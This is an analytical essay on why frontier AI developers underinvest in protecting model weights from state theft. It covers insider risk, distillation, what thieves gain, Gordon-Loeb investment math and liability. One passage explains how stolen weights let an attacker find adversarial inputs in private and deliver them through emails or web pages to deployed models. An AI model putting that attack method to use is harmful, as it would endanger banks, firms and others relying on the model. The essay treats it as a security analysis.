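Because spies are rare, screening employees for them mostly flags innocent people. If three of a company's 3,000 employees are spies, a method that flags 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else will flag two or three spies and about 150 innocent employees. Only about one in 63 flagged people would be a spy. The company could reasonably look more closely at everyone flagged, but it would be wrong to fire them or quietly end their careers.

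Governments have mistakenly treated people with Chinese ties as suspects. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest. A judge acquitted him of every charge in 2021 (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021), and the department ended the initiative the next year. A developer that treats its Chinese staff as suspects may drive some of them out, and those who stay will be less willing to report an approach from a foreign agent.

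A state can coerce honest people by threatening their relatives. An engineer with parents in China may pass every check and still get a message that the parents' jobs or freedom depend on cooperation. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work, so relatives there have little protection. Vetting is nearly useless here because it looks for problems in a person's past. The employer also can't protect a family in another country.

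An employer can still make it safe for a threatened employee to ask for help by offering a confidential contact, bringing in the FBI if the employee agrees, and moving the employee away from sensitive systems for a while without damaging their career. It can also arrange the work so that no employee can hand over the weights alone, which makes threatening any one employee less useful.

### How much a second person helps

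Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming willing to steal them, independently of the others. This rate is far above the known rate for cleared Americans, but a state would concentrate its recruiters on a small group. With *n* people, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If the theft takes two people, the relevant chance is that at least two are willing in the same year.

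| People with access | Chance per year of at least one willing thief | Chance per year of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Compartments reduce the number of people with access, which moves a developer down the table, and a two-person rule moves it to the right. In this example, either change alone cuts the risk to about a tenth. The benefit of a two-person rule could be larger, because two willing thieves would also have to find each other, which is dangerous when most colleagues would report them. But a state that has recruited one person can try to recruit a second, and then the chances of each person taking part are no longer independent.

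Schulte could copy the CIA's archive without anyone's approval because his administrator powers let him change the permissions himself. If every permission change had required a second administrator's approval, and if removing his powers had also closed his open session, he would have needed an accomplice or a technical flaw.

Requiring a colleague's approval for each access would be unworkable for ordinary documents, since thousands of engineers at Google read design files every day. The rule is better suited to weights because few people need to copy the raw file. But it doesn't protect what people know or overhear, so it wouldn't have stopped Fuchs, or the OpenAI engineer whom police arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device.

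Compartments can limit how much an insider can steal, but they slow research down, which is why Oppenheimer argued for open discussion at Los Alamos. He may have been right, since the laboratory had a working bomb within about two and a half years. Stricter compartments might have delayed the bomb, and the laboratory might still have employed Fuchs.

A second person is also useful only if they actually check. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days, so that Ding appeared to be at work. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the favor.

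## What a state gains by stealing weights

Every defense described so far uses up money, research time or employees' goodwill, so how much defense a developer needs depends on what a thief would gain. A state that stole a frontier model's weights could use the model without restrictions, get ahead by some months, use it to train better models and study its weaknesses. The state would also need other things, above all chips, and it can already get some of these benefits without stealing anything.

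### Use without restrictions

A state that uses a frontier model through the developer's service can lose access at any time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, which public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude models for phishing and for rebuilding its malware whenever security software detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic found and disrupted the operation, but the group had already extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data. If the group had run stolen weights on its own machines, Anthropic could not have detected its use of the model.

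The group was also using Anthropic's weaker models. In its cyber cases, Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have safeguards that make them much less useful for harmful hacking. A state that stole the weights of either one would have a stronger model than the group used and could remove its safeguards.

States can already run fairly good models in private. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the Chinese military has requested tools built on DeepSeek's models in procurement documents, and that Russian developers are adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine on machines with no network connection. A state's gain from theft is therefore the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could download or build.

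British and American government testers measured something close to that difference in July 2026, when they compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report these results:

| Hacking test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the V8 browser engine, out of 41, used to run the attacker's own code | 0 | 20 on average |
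| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts on that network | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed models, as a thief would. On this evidence, stealing weights in July would have given a state a model much better at hacking than any it could download, especially for the hardest work. The tests cover only hacking, though, and the gap may be smaller for tasks such as translation or sorting documents.

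### The chips a thief needs

The weights are useless without chips to run them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. The estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

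A state with a small share of the frontier's computing power can still run many copies of a model if it only wants to run one, not train it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model fits on 25 of them, or perhaps 40 with room for its working memory. At 40 chips per copy, the Horinger site could run about 2,000 copies. If each copy handles 50 jobs at a time, the site could run 100,000 AI hackers, analysts or programmers at once, or 45,000 at the low end of the estimate.

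That is plenty for an intelligence service but would be only one for every 14,000 people in China, far too few to serve the whole economy. The thief would probably also have to rewrite the software that runs the model, because the developer wrote it for different chips.

China supplements its own chips by renting foreign computing power through the cloud. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A state would be reckless to load stolen American weights onto a foreign company's servers, but it could move ordinary work there and free its own chips for the stolen model.

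### A head start that shrinks

Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were about seven months behind America's. If a state would have an equally good model of its own in seven months, stealing one gives it a head start of at most seven months. The head start is shorter if the model is already a few months old when it is stolen. If the model has been out for two months and the thief needs one more to get it running, the head start is four months.

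Developers now replace their models so often that a stolen copy can lose most of its commercial value before anyone has built a product on it. This is the best argument that weight theft matters less than it seems. In Fortune (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, compared a copied model to a used car, because buyers will want the new one with the latest features.

The argument that stolen weights soon lose their value assumes a single theft. An intruder who stays in the network, as Russia's SVR did for 22 months at SolarWinds, can also steal later models and keep the state's copy current. The argument also assumes that the state would have caught up anyway, which may be true for China but not for Russia, Iran or North Korea, which depend on what others publish. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, notes that Chinese developers have begun keeping their best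 models private, so these three countries may soon have less to download.

### A base for more training, and a target to study

A thief can also keep training the stolen model. Much recent progress has come from methods applied after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning, which usually cost far less than the run. A state with too few chips to train a frontier model from scratch might therefore have enough to improve a stolen one. It would also need good engineers and data, but China has plenty of both.

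A state could also use the stolen model to train a new one, a method called distillation. According to LawAI, a legal research group, distillation traditionally meant training a student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. Those probabilities contain much more information than the chosen output alone. Customers of a closed model normally see little beyond the text it produces, but a state with the weights can calculate all of the probabilities for as many questions as its chips allow, and the developer cannot cut off its access.

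Finding a model's weaknesses takes fewer chips than any other use of stolen weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an input make the model more likely to give a forbidden or mistaken answer, and can test millions of them in private. The attacker can then use the most effective ones against anyone who relies on that model, which might include banks, software companies and the American military. This works only while the victims use the stolen version or one that shares its flaws. The attacker must also get the input to the model, for example through an email or web page that it will read.

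### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

A state may not need to steal a model's weights if its companies can copy what the model does. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) set out their evidence of such copying in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

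The companies reached the models through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared. They also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They conclude that it makes development "significantly shorter" and cheaper, but they don't estimate in their summary how many months it saves.

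The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out well after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3. The mismatch doesn't cast much doubt on the copying, since the American developers had reported it too. According to Just Security, Anthropic found that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

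None of the usual defenses for weights would have stopped this distillation. The data went out as ordinary answers to customers, and if each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, it totaled about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of a 2-terabyte model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that generating the training data uses American chips, which spares China's own, and that other Chinese developers can then distill from the first copy.

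Sources disagree about how many months distillation saves. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's best models have stayed a few months behind America's because that is how long it takes to distill a model and release the result. It adds that America's lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. But a steady lag could have other causes, such as published research and engineers who change jobs. Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not level with it.

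According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, yet the model couldn't do the hardest hacking tasks. Anthropic's filters may have kept the most useful hacking answers out of that data, so K3 might have copied other abilities better. If so, distillation would work least well for the abilities developers guard most closely, which are the ones a state would steal the weights to get.

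People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, calls the charge of theft "nonsense" and considers distillation a form of learning from what others have done. LawAI thinks policy should focus on illegitimate access to the models instead. Either may be right, but weight security depends on how much ability distillation transfers. Distillation seems to be a good substitute for stealing an ordinary released model but a poor one for stealing a dangerous or secret model.

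### Whether the know-how matters more

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights gives another reason to doubt that weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Weights give a thief a working model at once, but an insight, such as a better way to train, can improve every model the thief builds later. RAND's example is the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots far more useful. A rival that stole it before publication would have gained no working model right away, but an advantage in each later generation.

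Insights are also easier to lose. The 20 experts RAND consulted considered theft through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some said a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. An insight stays valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone else discovers it.

How much a state gains from stolen insights depends on how many chips it has. According to RAND, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain per year. Suppose a state has a tenth of the chips it needs to match a frontier model with its present methods. If it steals a year's worth of insights, it needs only a third as many chips, but it still has less than a third of that number. If it steals the weights instead, it doesn't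 need to train the model at all.

In the near term, a country short of chips gains more from stealing a model's weights than from stealing the methods behind them, and China's shortage is severe. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A country with as many chips as its rival would probably prefer the methods. Someone who steals the weights can also work out some of those methods.

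### Where the loss would be worst

The objections about distillation and open weights are much weaker for an unreleased model. Outsiders can't query it, so they can't distill it, and the nearest public model may be far behind. If a state steals a model four months before its release, and would otherwise have matched it seven months after release, the theft saves it up to 11 months. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that China has reason to sabotage such models as well as steal them.

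A few months can also be enough if the results outlast the model. With Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A state that had such a model first could have found those flaws and kept them secret for its own use. The model would soon be out of date, but each flaw would remain useful until somebody else found and fixed it, which can take years.

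With biological weapons, the main danger is that a state loses control of its stolen copy, as the NSA apparently did with the hacking tools behind WannaCry, and that the copy reaches novices who need a model's help to make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would give novices this help.

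The largest possible gain comes from a model that speeds up AI research, but the shortage of chips would limit this gain too. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time on experiments that wait for chips, and a stolen model lets it do the other half, thinking and writing code, ten times faster. Work that took 100 days would then take 55, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Over a year, that would still add almost ten months of progress, more than China's whole lag. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that AI will accelerate research this dramatically by 2030.

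### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, but its technology chief declined to name the algorithms (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

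In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share them (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret.

This is the clearest public example of why a state might want an unreleased model. Anyone with the weights and a good team of mathematicians could try to find the same weaknesses. The benefit could last for years, because federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to the new encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. It isn't publicly known how much the weaknesses would help in practice.

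But a thief might not need the model, because a mathematical result may fit in a few pages, which an employee could carry out far more easily than terabytes of weights. The two companies also made their discoveries separately, which suggests that other laboratories will too. Good security would then give people time to replace the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

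### Whether closing other routes makes theft more attractive

Anthropic argues that as it blocks easier ways of copying its models, stealing the weights becomes more tempting. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that in November 2026 the American government and developers acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

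Anthropic's reasoning seems sound for distillation, because a company that can no longer copy a model's answers has more use for its weights. Chip controls make it harder to train a rival model, which makes theft more valuable, but they also make it harder to run a stolen one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the controls probably make theft more valuable overall, at least for a state that wants the model for spying or weapons rather than for its whole economy.

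A longer American lead also makes each theft more valuable. In its policy paper, Anthropic predicts that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The earlier example involved the theft of a two-month-old model that takes a month to set up. With an 18-month lead, that theft would give the state a head start of 15 months instead of four. If the policy works as Anthropic hopes, it will also make the company's own servers a much more valuable target.

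A greater reward for stealing weights won't necessarily lead to more successful thefts, because China's intelligence services may already be trying as hard as they can. There is no public evidence yet that they have shifted their efforts toward weights. Anthropic gains commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but it has no obvious reason to invent this drawback.

### The case against secrecy

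Some critics worry more about who already controls these models than about who might steal them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. When the American government restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A country in that position may see open weights as its only protection against being cut off. Amodei considers open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous abilities.

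The cryptography discoveries raise a similar worry about knowledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an article in the small newsletter The Rupture Brief, describes knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails as becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. Everyone else has to trust their judgment of how serious the flaws are. Cryptographers usually gain confidence in a system by letting many people attack it in public, but they can't test results they haven't seen.

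Strict security could make outside scrutiny harder. RAND expects that the highest levels of protection for insights would limit researchers' travel and communication. Staff who know only their own part of a project are less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous, and those who do notice are allowed to tell fewer people. RAND calls the question of whether spreading insights does more good than harm "highly contested" and does not take a side.

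Much of this is an objection to withholding information, but a developer can guard its weights and still publish its safety tests and let outside researchers query a model through an interface that doesn't export the weights. Theft by a state wouldn't spread power widely either, since the state would have strong reasons to keep the copy to itself. People who want open models would do better to ask developers to publish them than to rely on theft.

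The objection is strongest against the closed networks planned for SL5. A company that kept its best model inside one would have abilities that no customer, competitor or independent scientist could examine without the company's permission. Outside inspectors could work inside the secure site, but the company would choose them unless a law gave someone else that right.

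## How much security a company would buy for its own sake

A state that steals a frontier model may do a great deal of harm while costing the developer fairly little. The developer keeps its own copy and goes on selling access, and it loses no customers if the state quietly uses the stolen copy for spying. Most of the harm falls on the people the state spies on or attacks. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm to people other than the one whose decision causes it. A company that considers only its own interest will ignore that harm when it decides how much security to buy.

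### The Gordon-Loeb formula

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives companies a simple way to calculate how much security is worth buying, and economists who study the question usually start from it.

The calculation begins with the vulnerability, *v*, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds nothing to the security it already has. The potential loss, *L*, is what a successful attack would cost, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes it as a loss to the firm, so harm to outsiders doesn't count. If the company spends *z* on extra security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*). One of the curves that Gordon and Loeb consider is

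*S*(*z*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)

where α measures how much protection each dollar buys. If α is 0.02 per million dollars, the first $50 million halves the chance of a breach, and the next $50 million only brings it down to a third of the original.

The company gains the reduction in its expected loss and pays for the security, so its net benefit is [*v* − *S*(*z*)]*L* − *z*. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when *v*α*L* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1. Solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

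*z*\* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α

If *v*α*L* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the company should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of curves, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss *vL*. For the curve above, the limit is 25%. The first dollars spent remove most of the risk, so the company stops well before the cost approaches the loss it is trying to prevent.

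Their second family describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very exposed. In one example, with $400,000 at stake, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. This could apply to model weights. A developer that believes a leading state will get in regardless of its defenses has a financial reason not to spend much on trying to stop it.

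### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a state is certain to attack, its chance of success is 50% without extra security, and α is 0.02 per million dollars. A successful theft would cost the company $5 billion and society, including the company, $500 billion.

| | Company's own interest | Society's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $5 billion | $500 billion |
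| Best spending | $304 million | $3.49 billion |
| Remaining chance of theft | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Spending as a share of expected loss | 12% | 1.4% |

A loss 100 times as large justifies only about 11 times as much spending, because each dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company stops at $304 million because spending another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar, even though it would reduce society's by $100. At that level of spending, society's expected loss is still about $35 billion, and another $3.2 billion of security would cut it to about $3.5 billion.

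The company in this example was well informed, calculated correctly and bought a substantial amount of security, but most of the danger to other people remains.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added outsiders' losses to the calculation. They found that the extra spending that would be best for society is at most 37% of outsiders' expected losses. That limit is about $91 billion in this example, so it does little to narrow down the right amount.

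### Why states break the smooth curve

The formula assumes that every extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk a little. Gordon and Loeb justify this by imagining a company that already has some security and faces no new fixed costs. The assumption is reasonable for protection against criminals, since another analyst or a better login system will stop a few more of them.

Spending probably works differently against a leading state. An intelligence service can pick whichever route is still open, so its chance of success may hardly change until the company has closed every route. Some defenses also can't be bought in part, such as a shielded building or security features on a chip.

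Suppose a $3 billion program cuts a state's chance of success from 50% to 10%, and that spending less achieves nothing. The company has $5 billion at stake, so the program saves it an expected 40% of that, or $2 billion. The company declines because it would lose $1 billion, even though society would have gained $200 billion.

On the smooth curve, the company bought about an eleventh of the security that society wanted. Here it buys no protection against states, though it may still spend heavily on stopping criminals. It would buy protection against states only if its own loss from a theft were more than $7.5 billion. If an SL5 site cost $30 billion and achieved the same reduction, the company would buy it only if that loss were more than $75 billion.

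The 37% rule fails for curves like this. If the company stood to lose $8 billion, the program would save it $3.2 billion and be worth buying, even though it would cost 75% of the expected loss. A manager who followed the rule would spend no more than about $1.5 billion, which in this example buys no protection.

Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, gave the first counterexamples to the rule. One used a logistic curve, on which the chance of a breach falls slowly at first as spending rises, then steeply, then slowly again. That resembles the problem of defending against a state, but Hausken had to drop several of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions to get the result.

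Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* builds a counterexample from the curve *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *v* is the vulnerability before any spending, *z* is the amount spent, *b* is the price of complete protection, and *k* sets how quickly returns diminish. As *k* falls toward 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the curve beyond the point where the company stops spending makes it satisfy all the original conditions of the Gordon–Loeb model.

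Willemson then dropped one smoothness condition, which let *k* fall toward 1 and the best spending approach 100% of the expected loss. When *k* is close to 1, the curve is nearly a straight line, so almost every dollar buys the same protection until the risk is gone. A company that finds the first dollar worthwhile will then buy nearly all of the protection, even if it costs only slightly less than the expected loss.

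Willemson doesn't think any of these curves, including Gordon and Loeb's, necessarily describes a real defense. Nobody has measured the curve for state attacks on AI developers. The 37% rule is therefore a poor reason for a developer to reject an expensive program, although the developer can't assume the program will work either.

### Losses larger than the company

An average loss of $500 billion could come mostly from a small chance of a far larger loss. Suppose that 99 thefts in 100 do $1 billion of harm, and the other leads to a disaster that costs $50 trillion, nearly half a year of the world's output. The average is then about $501 billion, and almost all of it comes from the disaster.

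Now suppose the company is worth $300 billion and is liable for all the harm from a theft. It pays $1 billion in the ordinary cases. In the disaster it pays $300 billion and goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose nothing beyond that. Its average payment is about $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the average harm.

This is why a company's budget depends so little on tail risks, which are losses that are unlikely in any year but large enough to dominate the expected total. A $300 billion disaster and a $50 trillion one are equally bad for shareholders. A measure that prevented only the $50 trillion disaster would be worth $500 billion per theft to the world but $3 billion to shareholders.

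Anthropic has told investors that harm on this scale is possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's October 2026 filing for a share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Lawyers write these warnings broadly, and this one isn't specifically about theft, so it reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks such a disaster is. Anthropic's managers would suffer from one along with everyone else, but that doesn't make preventing it profitable.

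Gordon and Loeb wrote that their calculation is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where the loss could be catastrophic. It assumes a decision-maker cares only about the average result, but most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. The $3.49 billion in the worked example is therefore probably too low for society, if the other figures are right.

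Those figures are guesses, and the total depends heavily on the one-in-100 chance of disaster, which nobody can estimate from past cases. If the chance were one in 1,000, the average harm would be $51 billion, and on the smooth curve, society's best spending would fall to about $1.1 billion. At one in ten, the average harm would be $5 trillion and the best spending about $11.1 billion. Since the formula takes a square root, a 100-fold error in the chance changes the best spending about tenfold.

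The all-or-nothing program is an easier decision for society. Its benefit would be about $20 billion in the first case and $2 trillion in the second, both more than its $3 billion cost. With the original figures, it would be worth buying even if it cut the state's chance of success only from 50% to 45%, because that would save society $25 billion.

The decision is much closer for a company than for society. The security program is worth buying for the company's own sake only if theft would cost it more than $7.5 billion and the program works about as well as hoped. A sensible executive could doubt either condition, so uncertainty gives the company a decent reason to hold back, even when it gives society hardly any.

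### What breaches have cost companies

Event studies give some idea of the private loss by comparing a company's share price just after it announces a breach with the price expected from wider market movements.

Studies of how breaches affect a company's share price mostly find small losses. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found a fall of about 5% when intruders had reached confidential data, but no significant fall after other breaches. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a drop of about 0.6% after breaches of personal data. In 2018, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average loss at 0.8% over a week.

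Direct costs are usually small as well. Sasha Romanosky of RAND studied a database of more than 12,000 incidents and estimated in 2016 that a typical one costs a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Romanosky thought this might explain why companies don't invest more in security.

A 1% fall in value would cost a $300 billion company $3 billion, too little to justify the program in the example. A $1 trillion company would lose $10 billion, which is enough. The largest developers may therefore now be large enough that a publicly known theft would cost them more than good security would.

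But the share price would fall only if the theft became known, and a state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. If only one theft in five became known, the trillion-dollar company's expected loss in market value would be $2 billion per theft, and the program would again look like a bad deal.

Most of these studies are also about customer data, which isn't what the companies sell. SolarWinds' share price fell by about 40% within a week of news of its breach, because the attack had reached customers through its product. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost about a third of its market value in 2017 after hackers took data on more than 140 million Americans. The United States later charged four members of the Chinese military with that theft. Equifax's shares had recovered by mid-2019, but the theft can't be undone for the people whose records China now holds.

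In 2023, Chinese spies used a key stolen from Microsoft to read American officials' email. The harm fell mainly on the government, and Microsoft's shares rose by more than 50% that year. But after public criticism and a second break-in, Microsoft put an enormous number of engineers to work on security, at a cost that probably exceeded the $3 billion in the example. The case suggests that a company will spend this much under enough pressure, but that the pressure may come too late.

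The theft of a company's main product can be far more damaging. In 2011, the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel paid an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary for the source code of its turbine software. American prosecutors said that American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Much of the loss occurred because Sinovel was by far its largest customer and stopped buying. A state that stole a frontier model would rarely be such an important customer, since the best-known American developers don't sell their models in China.

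### What banks, defense firms and AI developers spend

Banks are among the heaviest private spenders on security. JPMorgan's chief executive told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity, and Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that it spent more than $1 billion a year. A 2020 survey by Deloitte and the industry group FS-ISAC found that financial companies spent about 0.5% of their revenue on cybersecurity. Banks bear more of the cost of weak security than most companies do, because thieves who break in can take their money and regulators inspect their defenses.

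Anthropic is now large enough to compare with them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Half a percent of that is $340 million. The similarity to the $304 million in the worked example is a coincidence, because the example's figures are invented.

Anthropic's 2025 estimate for ASL-3 implies a security staff of 150 to 300. At an assumed $500,000 per person, that staff would cost $75 million to $150 million a year, not counting equipment.

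A $3 billion program would be much bigger than that, but Anthropic could easily pay for it. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The program would take about 2% of that cash and equal 0.3% of the $895.4 billion that Rijo reports Anthropic has committed to computing power. Anthropic was also evidently willing to lose money for a while to get more chips. In the third quarter alone, it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

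Anthropic could probably afford to spend this much on stopping states, so if it spends less, it may expect too small a return or be more worried about delay. If strict security rules slowed its research enough to cost it 5% of a year's sales, it would lose $3.4 billion in revenue, more than the program itself costs. Much of that revenue would go to a competitor, so the loss to society would be much smaller than the loss to Anthropic. A company can therefore overestimate the social cost of security as well as underestimate the benefit.

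The US government is both the defense contractors' customer and the party that loses most if someone steals the plans of a fighter jet. It therefore sets the security rules for classified work and generally lets contractors include the cost in what they charge. The government's Information Security Oversight Office estimated that contractors spent a little over $1 billion a year in total on protecting classified information in the early 2010s.

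In 2016, the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal files from American contractors, including data on Boeing's C-17 transport plane. The whole industry's classified security budget was smaller than the cost of the program in the example, and states still got in. This fits the idea that moderate spending does little against them.

### The developer's own reasons to protect its weights

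A developer might object that this analysis underestimates how much it has to lose. Its weights are its main product and it has spent enormous sums on them, so it would surely guard them more carefully than a shop guards its customers' addresses. The $5 billion in the example is less than a month of Anthropic's revenue.

A developer has good commercial reasons to stop criminals who might sell its weights and competitors who might use them to undercut it. The same defenses also protect its training methods, its customers' data and its next model. Gordon and Loeb's formula leaves out spending that protects several things at once, so it may recommend too little spending even from the company's own point of view.

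The developer's private loss depends on what the thief does with the weights. A rival that used them to take a tenth of Anthropic's sales for a year would cost the company $6.8 billion in revenue, and less in profit. A spy agency that used them to break into other countries' networks might cost the company nothing until someone discovered the theft. The developer's loss also shrinks once it replaces the model, while the security flaws a state has found using the stolen model may stay useful for years.

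A company's interests therefore overlap most with society's for thefts by criminals and competitors, and least for a quiet theft by a state. A company that spent only for its own sake would probably get close to SL3 and then slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at roughly that level, but this only weakly supports the economic argument, because SL4 takes years to build and a company that badly wanted it might be at the same level today.

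Companies can also choose to care about more than their own losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Ordinary investors would find it hard to prevent this, because the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect most of the board.

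In the example, the company would buy the program if it gave even a little weight to outsiders' losses. It needs another $2.5 billion at stake to reach its $7.5 billion threshold, and outsiders stand to lose $495 billion. Counting each dollar of their loss as one cent of its own would add $4.95 billion.

Investors can't easily tell whether Anthropic makes decisions that way. Mowshowitz thinks the company understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, partly to sound like a normal business. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests, so the people a stolen model would harm can't sue on those grounds.

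## Whether liability, insurance, customers and competition make up the difference

People harmed by a stolen model could try to sue the developer. If they won often enough, the developer would have to treat their losses as its own. Insurers, customers and competitors might also give it reason to spend more on security than its own losses from a theft would justify.

### Liability and the limits of a company's wealth

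A company can't pay out more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, reasoned that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm like one that does $30,000 of harm, because either would take everything. An electric utility worth $200 million is in the same position if its nuclear plant could do $1 billion of harm. It may build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

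Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell proved that a negligence rule can make a company careful even when strict liability would not, because a company that takes enough care then avoids liability altogether. Under strict liability, more care only makes a payment less likely.

The invented figures from the earlier example show how this could work for a developer worth $300 billion. A $3 billion security program cuts a state's chance of stealing the weights from 50% to 10%. A theft costs the company $5 billion. It also does outsiders $1 billion of harm in 99 cases out of 100, and $50 trillion in the remaining case. The table gives the company's expected cost, including the cost of the program, if the victims always sue and win.

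| Legal rule | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Strict liability | $4.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Negligence, with the program as the required care | $4.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

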